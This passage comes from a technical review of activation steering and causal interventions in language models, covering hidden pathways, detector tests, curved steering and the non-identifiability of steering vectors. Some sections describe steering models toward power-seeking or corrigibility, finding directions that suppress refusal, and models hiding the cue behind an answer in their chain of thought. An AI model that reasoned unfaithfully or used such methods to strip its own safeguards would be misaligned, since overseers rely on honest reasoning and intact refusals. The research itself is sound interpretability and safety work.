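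Adding v to the state changes the output by about w·v on one prompt. Averaged over prompts the effect is w̄·v, where w̄ is the average gradient. Suppose that v may have length at most r. The product is then largest when v points along w̄:

v = r·w̄/‖w̄‖, with an effect of r‖w̄‖

In a swap, the effect is (w·d)(d·Δ), which is zero if the state never varies along d across inputs. The formula for an added vector has no d·Δ factor, so how the state varies across inputs matters only through the states at which the gradients are computed.

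In the two-dimensional example, the inputs still change the state by Δ = (1, 0), and the added vector has the same length as Δ, which is 1.

| Edit | Effect when w = (1, 1) | Effect when w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole state | 1 | 0 |
| Add the natural change (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Swap along the best direction | 1.207 | 0.5 |
| Add the best vector of length 1 | 1.414 | 1 |

For w = (1, 1), the best vector is (0.707, 0.707), and half of its squared length lies along a coordinate that doesn't vary with the inputs. For w = (0, 1), the best vector is (0, 1), an entirely dormant direction. This works because an added vector doesn't need a disconnected part to supply variation, as a swap does. In general, the best vector of the same length as Δ has 1/cos θ times the effect of the natural change. At 80 degrees this is 5.8 times the effect, compared with 3.4 times for the best swap.

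A gradient direction may still be a feature. In GPT-2 Small, the gradient of the later heads' attention clearly separated the two orders of the names, and a swap along it reduced the logit difference by 111.5%. In that case, the direction the model was most sensitive to was also one along which its activations varied between inputs. The objective doesn't require the two to match, so a researcher has to check whether they do.

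Curvature makes the argument less accurate for larger vectors. Their effect is closer to w̄·v + ½vᵀHv, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives, and the best direction can turn away from w̄ as the vector grows. Even for swaps, at least one trained DAS direction exceeded the first-order maximum at 4,894 of the 18,221 sites inside the network, mostly through attention. Steering vectors usually act at middle layers too, often at strengths chosen for a large effect. If nothing limits the vector's length, the first-order effect has no maximum, so the saturation of the loss or a later search over α determines the final vector. Bi-directional preference optimization stays closer to the linear case because it trains v and −v together. When its constant β is small, the second-order terms from the two signs roughly cancel.

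Using many prompts can also improve the trained direction, because averaging removes sensitivities that differ from prompt to prompt. If one prompt has the gradient (1, 1) and another has (1, −1), their average is (1, 0), which is the natural change. But if every prompt has the gradient (1, 1), the dormant component remains no matter how many prompts are used. A vector that makes every answer begin with the same word can persist for this reason.

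With long outputs, the loss sums the log probabilities of many tokens, and w̄ becomes a sum of many gradients. A direction that favors one word helps only where that word occurs, so this shortcut helps less when the response is long and varied. The first-order estimate is also less accurate for long outputs, because a vector added at every position affects later positions through attention, and these interactions increase with the number of edited positions. If the training text comes from the edited model, as in reinforcement learning, the vector also changes which words come next, and gradients computed on fixed text don't include that effect.

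Whole-state patching has no established equivalent for added vectors, and Tanyel and Ayvaz list finding one as an open problem. A researcher with suitable input pairs can still swap the state's component along the trained vector's direction v̂. If the vector has a strong effect when added but none when swapped, the inputs probably don't vary the state along it. A strong swap effect doesn't support the opposite conclusion. To first order, a swap along the shared gradient direction gives exactly the whole-state effect at any angle below 90 degrees, so the ratio of the two effects would be a reassuring one even at 85 degrees.

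The cosine between v̂ and the average change of the state is more informative here. At an angle of 85 degrees, the cosine is 0.087, so adding a vector along v̂ with the same length as the average change moves the state about eleven times as far along v̂ as changing the input does.

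## Checking whether the effect uses pathways that ordinary inputs never activate

If an edit moves the model's internal state much farther along a direction than changing the input does, it can create a state that no text would produce. The later layers still compute an answer from that state, possibly using parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary text. The edited model can then give the expected answer through a computation unrelated to the one the unedited model uses.

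Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that common edits shift a model's internal states away from their natural distribution. They examined three methods in language models: adding a difference of means, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping part of the state with a version of DAS. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must travel to match the points of another. For all three methods, edited states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other.

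An edit can produce an unnatural state even if every value it copies is natural. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r. The states (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the center, lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem.

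### Harmless departures and hidden pathways

Some departures from the natural states don't matter because later layers ignore them. Write ψ(h) for whatever the rest of the model computes from the state h. A change v is harmless in this sense if

ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every natural state h under consideration

The disconnected directions that Makelov and colleagues described are an example. Whether a change is harmless also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter the layers in between, which matters if the claim is about those layers.

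Other departures activate a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural states but becomes active after the edit and influences the output. Grant and colleagues call these departures pernicious. They illustrate them with a circuit of three units that reads a state of four numbers and answers "A" if the units' sum is above zero:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

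unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
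| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference of means | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference of means | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference of means changes the answer to "A" for both class B states. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is zero on all four natural states. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the whole effect comes from unit 1, which also produces the answer on a natural class A state. So even an unoptimized vector can work through a normally inactive pathway on one input and an ordinary pathway on another.

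Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited state onto the region between the natural class A states. The effect then disappears, and they conclude that it came from leaving that region. The example doesn't quite support this conclusion. The projected state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A states, and the circuit's sum for it is also zero. Projection also cancels the edit that worked through unit 1.

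A hidden pathway can also have effects that the researcher's test prompts don't reveal. In an extension of the circuit, unit 3 also contributes to a third answer, "C". Once the edit activates unit 3, a context signal that is too weak to produce "C" by itself can produce it. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change and note that ruling it out would require testing every possible context.

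Their proposed remedy is an extra term in the DAS loss. Let ĥ be the edited state, and let h* be the average of natural states that have the properties the edit should produce. Training then minimizes

DAS loss + ε [ ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*) ]

where ε sets the strength of the penalty. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. On synthetic data, training a version of the penalty without the DAS loss reduced the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs, directions that stayed closer to natural states also tended to work better on classes absent from training.

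The penalty discourages both harmless and harmful departures. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out, and that they have no general method for telling which departures are harmful.

### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In a real model, nobody knows which successful edits used a hidden pathway, so there is no answer key for scoring a detector. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made one by adding such pathways to four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and the Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each pathway starts with a unit that computes

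a = ReLU(u·x − b), where b = (largest u·x on any benchmark prompt) + margin

Here x is the last token's input to the MLP at a layer after the edit, and u is a direction of length one. The margin is between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations of u·x. The unit therefore outputs exactly zero on every benchmark prompt and doesn't change the model's answers. An edit that pushes u·x above b activates the unit. For most pathways, exceeding b by one standard deviation shifts the difference between the two answers' logits by about 3.

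Each modified model contains 24 of these units. Half respond to directions in which x varies a lot, so moving too far along an ordinary direction can activate them. The other half respond to directions in which x hardly varies. Liu and Chen built four families of pathways, which differ in where the units send their output:

| Family | Destination of the output | What is abnormal when the pathway is active |
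|---|---|---|
| Silent | Directly to the residual stream | A unit that is always zero becomes active |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | That neuron leaves its normal range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Some of those neurons leave their normal ranges |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each clipped to its normal range | Only the combination of values |

The silent, hijack and distributed pathways are visible to anyone who checks one unit at a time. In-range pathways are not.

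The models performed two tasks with one-word answers. On the gender task, a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he", not "she". On the agreement task, "The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are". The edits included whole-state patches, difference-of-means edits at up to five times normal strength, and several kinds of DAS. Liu and Chen ran 928 configurations, each a combination of model, task, edited site, pathway family and random seed, totaling 1,405,500 edits. For comparison, some configurations had no planted pathways.

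Liu and Chen ran each edit with the pathways on and again with them off. An edit succeeds if the model switches to the other input's answer. They call a successful edit a wrong-mechanism success if its answer reverses when the pathways are off. They call any edit pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the logit difference in favor of its answer.

### Distance from natural states is a poor guide

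An obvious detector measures how far the edited state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested several versions:

- the distance to the nearest natural state;
- the local PCA distance, which fits a flat surface through the 30 nearest natural states and measures the distance to that surface;
- the Mahalanobis distance, D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the natural states, so that a departure counts for more in a direction that rarely varies.

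*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patched state if D exceeds 2. It then labels the departure pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the effect of the original difference between the inputs. This rule would also give that label to a strong edit that worked through the model's normal mechanism. The threshold of 2 also looks too low. For a normal distribution in k dimensions, D² averages k, so with hundreds of dimensions almost every natural state would exceed it.

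Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success, so guessing gives 0.5. The nearest-neighbor and local PCA distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task, depending on the model and pathway family, and at most 0.62 on the agreement task. Wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were. The Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82.

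Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the natural mechanism often needs a larger edit. Distance carries some information when failed edits are included, with local PCA distance scoring between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying pathway-dominated edits. But researchers usually want to interpret edits that worked, and for those a short distance is no evidence that the edit avoided the planted pathway. A long distance doesn't reliably indicate harm either. In a small synthetic network, thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful departures also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones.

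Grant and colleagues had proposed a more elaborate check, which isolates the off-manifold part of an edited state, adds it to other natural states and measures how much the output changes. The check did well in the synthetic network, with an AUROC of 0.87 among successful edits, but its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 in the language models.

### Optimization uses a hidden pathway when one is easy to reach

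Liu and Chen trained DAS directions on the modified models and checked how the successful swaps produced their answers. For the three visible families, the table gives the share of successful swaps that were pathway-dominated.

| Model | Gender task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

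The loss depends only on the answer, so training uses whichever pathway is easier. In GPT-2, the natural signal for agreement is strong, and DAS mostly did not use the planted alternative. Training relied less on in-range pathways, whose shares were 6% to 25% on the gender task.

Liu and Chen also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the original DAS direction or the 32 directions in which the site's state varies most. Without access to the model's main signal, it should mostly fail. On the gender task with visible pathways, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

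Liu and Chen trained DAS directions on the original models, which had no planted pathways, then applied them to the modified models at 0.2 to 4 times the strength of the normal swap. On the gender task, visible pathways dominated 31% to 77% of the successes. A direction can therefore activate a pathway that played no part in its training if researchers later increase its strength, as they routinely do when searching for a good α.

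### The clamping test

Since the state at the edited site doesn't reveal which pathway produced the answer, Liu and Chen look at the layers after it. Their test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), requires natural prompts but no knowledge of the planted units:

1. Run the unedited model on natural prompts and group them by answer. For each MLP neuron after the edited layer, record the range between the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles of its values at the last token.
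2. Run the edited model and record its answer and the logit difference z.
3. Repeat the edited run, but force each of those neurons into the range for natural prompts with the same answer. Clamp the neurons layer by layer, so that later layers receive the corrected values.
4. Compute how much of the logit difference disappeared, as a fraction of the typical size of z on natural prompts:

HPC = max(0, sign(z)·(z − z_clamped)) / median|z|

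Suppose z is typically 3 on natural prompts. If an edit raises z to 4 and clamping reduces it to 0.4, HPC is (4 − 0.4)/3 = 1.2, so abnormal activity contributed more to z than the typical natural margin of 3. If the edit's changes have no effect on later layers, clamping leaves z unchanged and HPC is zero.

For visible pathways, HPC had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 among successful edits in every model. These scores are partly circular because the natural range of a silent unit is zero. Clamping the unit to that range switches it off, which is nearly the same operation that produced the labels. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible families as a check that the test works at all.

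The test often failed on in-range pathways, which are the harder case, because clamping cannot correct a neuron that is already within its range. Its AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, and in GPT-2 it was 0.94 on agreement but 0.54 on gender. A variant first projects the activity of each later layer onto a flat surface through the 30 nearest natural examples, which can also remove abnormal combinations of activity. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen, but on the gender task it reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

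The test is also limited because it clamps only MLP neurons, and only at the last token, so it doesn't cover pathways that run through attention or other positions. This matters for trained directions because Tanyel and Ayvaz had traced much of the excess effect of these directions to changes in attention. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself and distort the estimate. Results for any one configuration are not very stable either. When Liu and Chen reran a GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853.

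A researcher testing a steering vector that changes whole responses would have to choose what counts as the same output. One option is to compare refusals induced by a vector with refusals that the unedited model gives to ordinary prompts. Liu and Chen tested only one-word decisions, and the only vectors they added were scaled differences of means.

### How often it happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways can show that a detector fails, because missing one known case is enough. They also show that training will use such a pathway if it is easier than the model's own mechanism. They are not evidence of how often real models contain such pathways, and Liu and Chen deliberately made theirs easy to activate, with strong effects.

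To look for natural cases, they applied the clamping test to the original models and measured the share of successful edits with an HPC above 1. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, this share was at most 0.8% in every task, and usually zero, for whole-state patches, differences of means and ordinary DAS. It was zero for the same methods in Qwen2.5-7B.

Even restricted DAS mostly passed this check. In Pythia-6.9B, when Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the ordinary DAS direction, training still found directions that succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples. None of the 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This is likely because the model spreads the relevant signal over more directions than the restriction removed, as Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in their dispute with Makelov and colleagues.

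Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 restricted successes had an HPC above 1 when Liu and Chen excluded one direction of greatest variation, and 47 of 155 did when they excluded four. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All occurred when they edited the last token at layer 20, where ordinary DAS produced only 2 in 808 successes. The neurons involved are active on natural inputs, but the edit pushed them outside their normal range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody can switch off an unplanted pathway to confirm its role.

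The low rates elsewhere are good evidence against the visible kind of hidden pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways were visible, but at most 2.6% when they were in-range. A rate near zero is therefore almost no evidence against pathways that use unnatural combinations of normal values. An added vector trained for a strong effect could also behave worse than the edits in this study.

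### Keeping edits near natural states

A trainer can also discourage hidden pathways during optimization. Liu and Chen added a penalty to DAS based on how far the activity of later layers is from the activity that natural inputs with the intended answer produce. Grant and colleagues' penalty applies to the edited state itself. On GPT-2's gender task with visible pathways, Liu and Chen's penalty reduced the pathway-dominated share of successes from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell modestly, from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty helps only if training can reach the natural mechanism. Under restricted DAS, 92% to 100% of the remaining successes on this task still came mainly from visible pathways. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

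Another approach corrects the model's internal state after steering. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on one billion internal states. They mixed each steered state with random noise, then used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps, which moved the state toward states typical of its training data. For sparse autoencoder directions and persona vectors in Llama models with 8 billion parameters, this correction made the text more fluent at the same strength of the target concept.

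The correction takes a lot of computation. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 graphics card. The diffusion model for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3.4 billion parameters, so 20 steps take roughly eight times as much arithmetic as the language model's pass over a token. The method also corrects only the state at the edited site, and Liu and Chen's results show that a state can be close to natural ones there and still activate a hidden pathway.

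Researchers have also steered along curved paths instead of straight lines. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the damage from steering as a function of how far the line strays from the natural states. If those states lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves it. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict further numbers with about the right mean and spread. As the mean went from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the model's states traced a curve. Steering in a straight line from the 300 end until the predicted mean reached 500 also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along a smooth curve through the average natural states moved the mean and kept the spread close to 100. A related method that steers with a family of probes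 worked only between about 300 and 500. Sarfati and colleagues tested only numerical tasks.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B, using weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each task, they fitted one curve to the natural states and another to the natural output probabilities. They then steered from one value to another along each kind of path and added up how far the outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs. Curved paths lowered the total from 0.93 to 0.34 for weekdays and from 13.49 to 5.21 for ages. On average, they reduced it by a factor of 2.8.

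They also ran the experiment in reverse, which is more relevant to optimized edits. They specified a path of natural outputs and used gradient-based optimization to find internal states that would produce it. These states followed the natural curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.47 to 0.78 compared with 0.23 to 0.42. Optimization can therefore recover natural states when the target describes the whole range of outputs in detail. However, they searched only the 32 directions in which natural states vary most, and the R² did not measure movement outside the directions that the natural curve occupies. An unrestricted search might also have used dormant directions.

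Fitting the curve required knowing the order of the weekdays or ages in advance, and no such order is available for refusal or sycophancy. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead learns the surface from unlabeled states. The steering paths in *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which a trained network produces, also bend sharply, but a curved path doesn't necessarily pass through natural states.

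In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) applied curved paths to behaviors relevant to safety. They mapped the state into a space where a curved surface becomes flat, added a steering vector there, and mapped the result back. The table compares this method with adding a difference of means. The first four rows give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the target answer, and the last four give the increase in a judge's score out of 100.

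| Behavior | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Humor | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
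| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curved steering did better on most of the multiple-choice behaviors, but in Llama it was much worse for humor and rudeness. It also needed 8,000 to 10,000 example conversations per behavior, and the mapping adds computation at every generated token. Raval and colleagues used only synthetic data to compare how far the two methods strayed from the natural surface. When the curvature was high, the curved method strayed about a third as far as the other. For the language models, the table gives only the size of the effect.

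## Comparing directions from different training runs and methods

The checks so far examine one direction at a time. A researcher can also find a second direction for the same behavior, using a new random start or another method, and compare the two. If they match, the result at least isn't an accident of one run. Optimized directions often don't match, and two that steer a model about equally well can be almost perpendicular. There are three main explanations: later layers may ignore the components in which the directions differ, the model may have several features for one behavior, or the directions may be separate shortcuts.

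### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(v₁, v₂) = (v₁·v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 4,096, as in Llama 3 8B, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.03.

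A cosine of 0.2 is therefore about 13 standard deviations above chance, but the vectors still mostly differ. The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, and here it is only 4%.

The chance level is also higher for vectors computed from a model's states, because those states vary much more along some directions than along others. If the variation were spread evenly over 60 dimensions, the cosines between unrelated difference vectors would have a standard deviation of about 0.13. To control for this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pair ordinary texts at random and average 30 differences between their states. The resulting vector has the statistics of a difference of means but does not correspond to any concept. A comparable control for a trained vector would be one trained the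 same way toward an unrelated target.

Differences of means are fairly repeatable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors computed from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference vector from 500 pairs on most datasets. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which raises the cosine. If the pairs are independent, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference corresponds to about 0.76 between vectors from two separate sets of 100. Trained vectors can agree much less. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports low cosines even between vectors that differ only in their random seed.

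### Components that later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behavior cannot single out one steering vector. For a small edit, the output logits o are approximately

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the state h. The null space of J contains every vector n for which Jn = 0. Adding such a vector changes nothing, because

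J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Any multiple of n also works, so if the null space contains even one direction, infinitely many vectors produce the same output as v. Researchers who look only at outputs cannot tell which of these vectors the model uses.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show how large the null space is in a real model. J changes from prompt to prompt, and an ignored component has to be in the null space for all of them. The residual stream also carries the vector directly to the output matrix, which has many more rows than columns, so probably very few directions have exactly zero effect. It is more realistic to argue that many directions may have effects too small to notice.

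Ignored components would explain some of the disagreement between training runs. If a component doesn't affect the loss, its gradient is zero, and plain gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. Suppose that every run learns the same part s and keeps a random leftover n of about the same length. The leftovers are nearly perpendicular to s and to each other, so

cos(v₁, v₂) ≈ ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)

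If the leftover accounts for 80% of the squared length, the cosine is 0.2 even though both runs learned the same thing. Starting from zero or penalizing the vector's length should remove most of this difference. Adam, a common optimizer, rescales each coordinate separately and can introduce new ignored components.

### Testing equivalence with random vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They computed differences of means for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, each from 50 pairs of prompts, and applied them at the middle layer. They then added a random vector perpendicular to v and used pretrained classifiers to score the trait in the model's responses. They measured the effect with Cohen's d (the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation) and counted values below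 0.2 as negligible. Cohen's d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen over ten random vectors per trait.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the random vectors had length one, while v was a raw difference of means whose length the paper doesn't give. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length one would rotate it by less than six degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.995), so the test would compare v with a near copy of itself.

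In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath scaled the perpendicular vector to the length of v, added it, and measured how far the next-token logits moved. They moved 85% to 105% as far as they had under steering with v in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama, so these vectors affected the later layers.

Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the same data as support for equivalence, because replacing v with a random vector of equal length moved the logits further than adding the perpendicular vector did. But replacing v also moves the state further. Two perpendicular vectors of length L are √2·L apart, while adding one of them moves the state by only L. If the logits moved in proportion to the state, the ratio of the logit shift from adding to the shift from replacing would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.68 for Llama. Llama's lower ratios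 suggest that it is more sensitive to v than to a random direction, but not that random directions have no effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space by counting the directions in which the model's states vary across 200 prompts. They found between 57 and 139 and treated all the others as inert. With 200 prompts, this count cannot exceed 199, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would count as inert regardless of how the model works. More importantly, the method would also treat the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described as if they were inert. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the two null spaces coincide.

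It also matters whether v itself changed the trait. Two steered models will get the same score if neither vector has much effect, and the tables of trait scores compare steered models only with each other. In Llama, steering typically shifts the logits by about 0.25 to 0.6 per token, which is modest. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the direction of greatest variance in the same states. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but Cohen's d between the steered models' scores stayed below 0.27. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so they could equally have steered in the opposite direction, and if the component strongly affected sentiment, that should have changed the result. That both vectors steer weakly is a simpler explanation than that two vectors with a cosine as low as −0.54 are equivalent.

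Short vectors are also uninformative because small changes to a language model's state generally have little effect on its output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes large regions within which moving the state barely changes the output, with sharp boundaries between them. Even a short step along a genuine feature may therefore have no visible effect. A fair test would use a perpendicular vector of the same length as v and show that v alone has a large effect, while the perpendicular vector has little effect both alone and when added to v.

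### Four vectors for more faithful reasoning

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared trained and untrained vectors on a task where steering had a clear effect. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the cue. They made a vector for mentioning it in four ways:

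- a difference of means between the model's own responses that did and didn't mention the cue;
- a difference of means between artificial responses written from templates;
- gradient training toward responses that mention the particular cue;
- gradient training toward one fixed response, in which the model decides to consider the hints in the problem but names no cue.

On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, all four vectors raised the share of responses that mentioned the cue by 0.24 to 0.28 in Gemma-3 12B, the largest model. They had almost no effect in Gemma-3 4B. The first vector raised the share in the 12B model from 0.62 to 0.89. The model chose the cued option about as often as before (0.35 of the time, compared with 0.32), but the share of those choices made without mentioning the cue fell from 0.31 to 0.05.

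Nguyen and colleagues also compared the vectors' directions, for the professor cue on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Vectors compared | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two differences of means | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| The two trained vectors | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| A difference of means and a trained vector | −0.03 to 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

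The trained vectors were almost perpendicular to the differences of means in every model, and the researchers concluded that similar behavior doesn't imply a shared direction. However, the similar behavior was seen on MMLU, where vectors at layer 10 had large effects, while the cosines with the differences of means are for GPQA vectors at layer 15. In the GPQA setting, the first vector's effect was only +0.06, with a 90% interval of ±0.09. It made 22% of responses start mentioning the cue and 16% stop. Comparing the four MMLU vectors with each other would be more convincing.

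The equal effects on MMLU are also weaker evidence than they seem that the vectors are equally good. The starting share was 0.62, so no vector could add more than 0.38. The first vector produced the same increase, 0.28, at strengths of both 2.5 and 7.5. Once an effect has leveled off, vectors of different quality can produce the same score. The four methods don't include a random vector of equal length, which would show how much of the increase is specific to these directions.

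The two trained vectors agreed well above chance, although only one of their target texts named the cue. They may share a feature for paying attention to hints. They could also share a shortcut, because Nguyen and colleagues trained both on the same prompts with the same kind of loss. Agreement between training runs can't rule out a shortcut that is equally easy to learn in every run.

Agreement between vectors also doesn't guarantee that they work. Nguyen and colleagues computed template-based differences of means for four cues at one middle layer. The average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.88 in Gemma-3 4B, the same as in the 12B model. The smaller model represents the difference between the two kinds of text consistently, yet steering it had almost no effect on whether it mentioned the cue.

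### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for one behavior

Researchers can also use optimization to look deliberately for different vectors that have the same effect. One procedure starts with a steering vector that makes a model answer ordinary requests with computer code. It trains a second vector to produce the same state at a later layer while keeping it perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, the procedure finds roughly 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that make the model write code. The vectors also work on prompts not used to train them.

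It is implausible that the model has 800 separate features for writing code. A natural alternative is that each vector contains a small component along a single code direction u. By the Pythagorean theorem, though, the squared cosines between u and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. If m vectors each have a cosine of at least c with u, then

m·c² ≤ 1

For m = 800, c can be at most 0.035. The chance level in 2,048 dimensions is 0.022, so about one in twenty random vectors would have at least that much overlap. If such a small component were enough to make the model write code, many random vectors of the same length should do so too.

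The average of the first 20 vectors does not make the model write code, which is more evidence against this explanation, because averaging would keep their shared component along u. Scaling the average back up to the length of the individual vectors restores the effect. The original vector has a length of 7, whereas the others have lengths of about 20 and stop working when shortened to 7. So the effect depends on pushing the state far enough, and many combinations of directions can produce it.

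The vectors' length suggests that these are unnatural edits, although the training didn't penalize length and might have found shorter vectors if it had. A more direct test would measure the components of the unedited model's states along each vector while it writes code. Different vectors should become active in different code-writing contexts if they are redundant features, while the components along most of them should hardly vary if they are adversarial directions.

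### Several directions for refusal

Researchers have argued that refusal directions differ because several real mechanisms control refusal. Earlier work had suggested that a single direction largely determines whether a chat model declines a harmful request. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for others. Their loss rewarded directions that could both induce and suppress refusal, and penalized changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. These directions reduced the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, less than the difference-of-means direction did.

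They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A cone consists of all combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Directions sampled from inside the cones generally influenced refusal, though the weakest samples became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger models supported larger cones.

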